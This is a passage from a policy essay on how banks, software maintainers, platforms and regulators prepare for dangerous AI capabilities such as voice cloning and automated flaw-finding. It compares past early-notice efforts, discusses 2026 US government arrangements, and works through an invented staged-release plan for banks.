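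No single fix can repair voice authentication everywhere, because a bank's new security check protects only its own customers and every other bank has to choose, test and explain its own replacement. A national law needs votes from people who may not agree that there is a problem. No single body could carry out all the measures that Bernardi and colleagues suggested for AI-made election propaganda, which range from criminal penalties and public awareness campaigns to checks that social media users are human and, in extreme cases, a new election.

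A missed deadline could also do more harm with a voice cloner than with a software flaw. Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because a break-in usually requires several flaws and anyone able to do the rest of the work could probably find another one. But anybody can use a finished voice cloner immediately. If banks aren't ready by the deadline and the developer releases the tool anyway, their customers may lose their savings.

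### Six conditions, with exceptions

It seems to help when a specific organization receives the model or the advice. Mozilla received Mythos Preview itself and repaired its own browser, whereas OpenAI addressed its advice on voiceprints to nobody in particular. But Senator Brown wrote to six firms about voiceprints in 2023, and at least two of them, Schwab and Wells Fargo, were still using voiceprints three years later. The firms had to answer his letter, but nobody required them to change their systems.

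People also need a task they can finish. In 2019, OpenAI suggested that the public become more sceptical of online text, which has no clear end point, and little came of it outside research. But a concrete task isn't always enough, since many banks didn't phase out voice authentication.

Project Zero's record suggests that people get work done when they know the end date, and OpenAI gave banks no date. An AI developer can't promise one as firmly as Project Zero can, because a rival may release first. Software researchers have begun to face the same problem. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who agreed a five-day embargo with the makers of several versions of Linux so they could prepare their patches together. Other people had independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours, before any patches were ready. Microsoft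 confirmed attacks within a day.

Access to the capability made a large difference to Mozilla but little to banks, which could have tested their systems with ElevenLabs's service long before OpenAI's preview. The Grover team didn't need the full GPT-2 to build its detector.

Volunteer maintainers fell behind on Anthropic's reports while companies with paid programmers repaired their own code, and the most obvious reason is that the volunteers lacked money and staff. Setting a deadline does not give an organisation the staff to meet it. When American officials proposed cutting federal agencies' deadline for installing patches from weeks to three days, one specialist told Information Security Buzz that this would be too fast for many organisations still working by hand. But money is not enough either. In October 2025, Google and Meta, which are among the richest companies in the world, often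 failed to label videos from their own generators.

Finally, people are more likely to act if doing nothing hurts them. Banks could trace few losses to voiceprints, which shortened calls, and many kept using them. Google's Project Zero makes inaction embarrassing by publishing a list of overdue repairs, *Reporting Transparency*. But embarrassment doesn't always get flaws fixed. On 3 November 2026, the list had six unfixed flaws that were past their deadline, and five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

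### Too few cases

The table applies the six conditions to five groups that had a chance to prepare. Many of the entries are judgements.

| | Public and platforms, GPT-2 | Banks, Voice Engine | Platforms, Sora | Volunteer maintainers, Mythos Preview | Mozilla, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | A few | Banks in general | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concrete task | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
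| Known end date | No | No | No | Usually 90 days | Rivals expected "soon" |
| Access for testing | Four research partners | Rivals' tools | Rivals' tools | Rarely | Yes |
| Money and staff | Platforms only | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Cost of inaction | Small | Small, as far as banks could tell | Small | Publication of the flaw | Attacks on its own users |
| Finished in time | No known defence | Several large firms hadn't | Mostly not | Probably a tenth of reported flaws at most | 271 repairs |

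The table's five cases are too few to show which of the six conditions matter, because six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. The closest comparison is between Mozilla and the volunteer maintainers, both of whom dealt with flaws found by the same model in the same months. But Mozilla had the model, paid programmers and control over its own updates, while many volunteers had none of these. Any one of the three might explain the difference, or Mozilla might have needed all of them.

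Other causes also contributed. Platforms began to label more AI videos in 2026 just after embarrassing audits, when they were facing new laws and Sora 2 had filled their feeds with fakes. Hindsight also affects the table's entries, because whoever fills them in knows how each case turned out and may judge how clear a task was by whether people succeeded at it.

An experiment could separate some of these causes. In November 2026, Anthropic had several thousand confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported, though some were duplicates. It could report them in random order, offer paid help to a random half of the projects, and compare how many flaws each half repaired. A regulator could try something similar with banks, though nobody can run such an experiment on national laws.

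### Early notice in 2026

The American government has started to arrange early notice of dangerous models. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may choose those partners together with officials.

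Developers don't have to take part in the government review of AI models under President Trump's executive order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order's section on this doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval. The binding part of the order applies to defenders. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, must issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems. The order also created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches. This ties early notice to repair work, which OpenAI's previews of Voice Engine and Sora did not do.

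Though voluntary, the arrangement has not always looked that way. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that OpenAI agreed in June to let the government preview its latest models. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve companies' releases.

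A hospital or regional bank can't plan to use early access if it doesn't know how to apply, and potential recipients have had trouble finding out the rules. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from both left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials had shown the framework to large companies but largely left out open-source developers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the trusted partner programme.

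In September, six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies now have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These deadlines may make the developers more careful, but they set no tasks for banks or software maintainers.

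One proposal does deal with the people who receive a warning. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five large banks about it. They issued no rules, written record or public statement. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, proposes that regulators say in advance what would prompt such a meeting and who must attend. Regulators would then send a written summary, and each bank would have to pass it to its board's risk committee and document its response.

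Shah thought the banks might already face legal risk for doing nothing. If one of them suffers a break-in that the warning could have helped it prevent, shareholders might sue its directors for ignoring a red flag, and the FTC might call its security unreasonable. No court has decided whether a private briefing of this kind counts in such cases, and without a record neither side could easily prove what the officials said. Regulators may prefer to leave no record because courts can demand documents and later officials may feel bound by them. Shah answered that the banks' lawyers are already guessing what the meeting required of the banks. His proposal would stay confidential, and it isn't in force.

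The conditions developers set for release mostly concern their products. OpenAI said widely available voice cloning should come with a consent check and a list of forbidden voices, and Anthropic waited for stronger safeguards before offering a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. Both conditions are sensible, but a developer could meet them while every bank still accepted a cloned voice as proof of identity. The European Union's labelling rules are binding, but their dates don't depend on when developers release models.

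### A preview with a plan

Suppose a developer has built the first convincing voice cloner and expects a rival to offer one in about eight months. In one country, 40 banks use voiceprints to identify 20 million customers. All numbers in this example are invented. The developer could publish a blog post, as OpenAI did, advising banks to stop using voiceprints. A more demanding plan might work as follows.

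The developer first goes to the banking regulator, which knows which banks use voiceprints and has power over them. Each bank names a manager responsible for the change. Every bank must stop letting callers hear account information or move money based only on a matching voice, or on a matching voice plus details that a thief could look up.

The banks test their systems without receiving the model. Staff volunteer their voices, the developer clones them, and the bank plays the clones to its own phone system using test accounts. It repeats the test after changing its checks. If a share *p* of cloned calls would get through, the chance that none succeeds in 300 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A bank that stops all 300 can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, at least for this cloner and for voices like its volunteers'. It should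 use many different voices, because 300 calls with the same three clones would not be independent.

The developer plans to release the tool in month 7. Until then, the regulator publishes a count of progress at each milestone.

| End of month | Milestone for all 40 banks | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name a manager and list what a voice match opens | 36 banks |
| 2 | Test the existing system with clones | 33 banks |
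| 5 | Change the checks | 28 banks, with 15 million customers |
| 6 | Pass the repeat test | 34 banks, with 18 million customers |

Under the plan, if the banks that have passed by month 6 serve fewer than 95% of the customers, the developer postpones the release once, to month 9. Here they serve 90%, so the developer postpones it. Each late bank must give the regulator a finishing date. When the developer's tool or a rival's comes out, the regulator orders any bank that hasn't passed to switch off its voiceprints that day and have staff identify callers in other ways.

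Suppose the rival arrives in month 8, as expected. By then four more banks have passed, and the remaining two have 500,000 customers in total. Those customers wait longer on the phone for a while, but a cloned voice can't open their accounts through the voiceprint system. If the rival had arrived at the end of month 5, the same order would have covered the 12 banks that hadn't changed their checks, which have 5 million customers, and any of the other 28 that hadn't yet passed the repeat test.

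Under this rule, a slow bank has to pay for longer calls and deal with annoyed customers. If the release waited until every bank was ready, the slowest one could hold it up, and the extra time would be useless once the rival had arrived. If the release came on a fixed date without the order, customers would bear the consequences of a bank's slowness.

The regulator might publish only totals at first, because a list of unprepared banks would help thieves. Project Zero can name the product in its public list because knowing that Android has a flaw somewhere doesn't tell an attacker much. Secrecy may protect banks less than they expect, though, since several advertise that they use voiceprints.

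The plan's weakest point is that a developer can't order a bank to take part. Without a willing regulator, the developer could offer tests, pay for help at small banks and publish a count, but a bank that wanted to keep calls short could ignore all of it. The plan also has to start before a rival's product goes on sale. In March 2024 ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning, so a seven-month programme would have come too late for banks, and only the order to switch voiceprints off would still have been useful.
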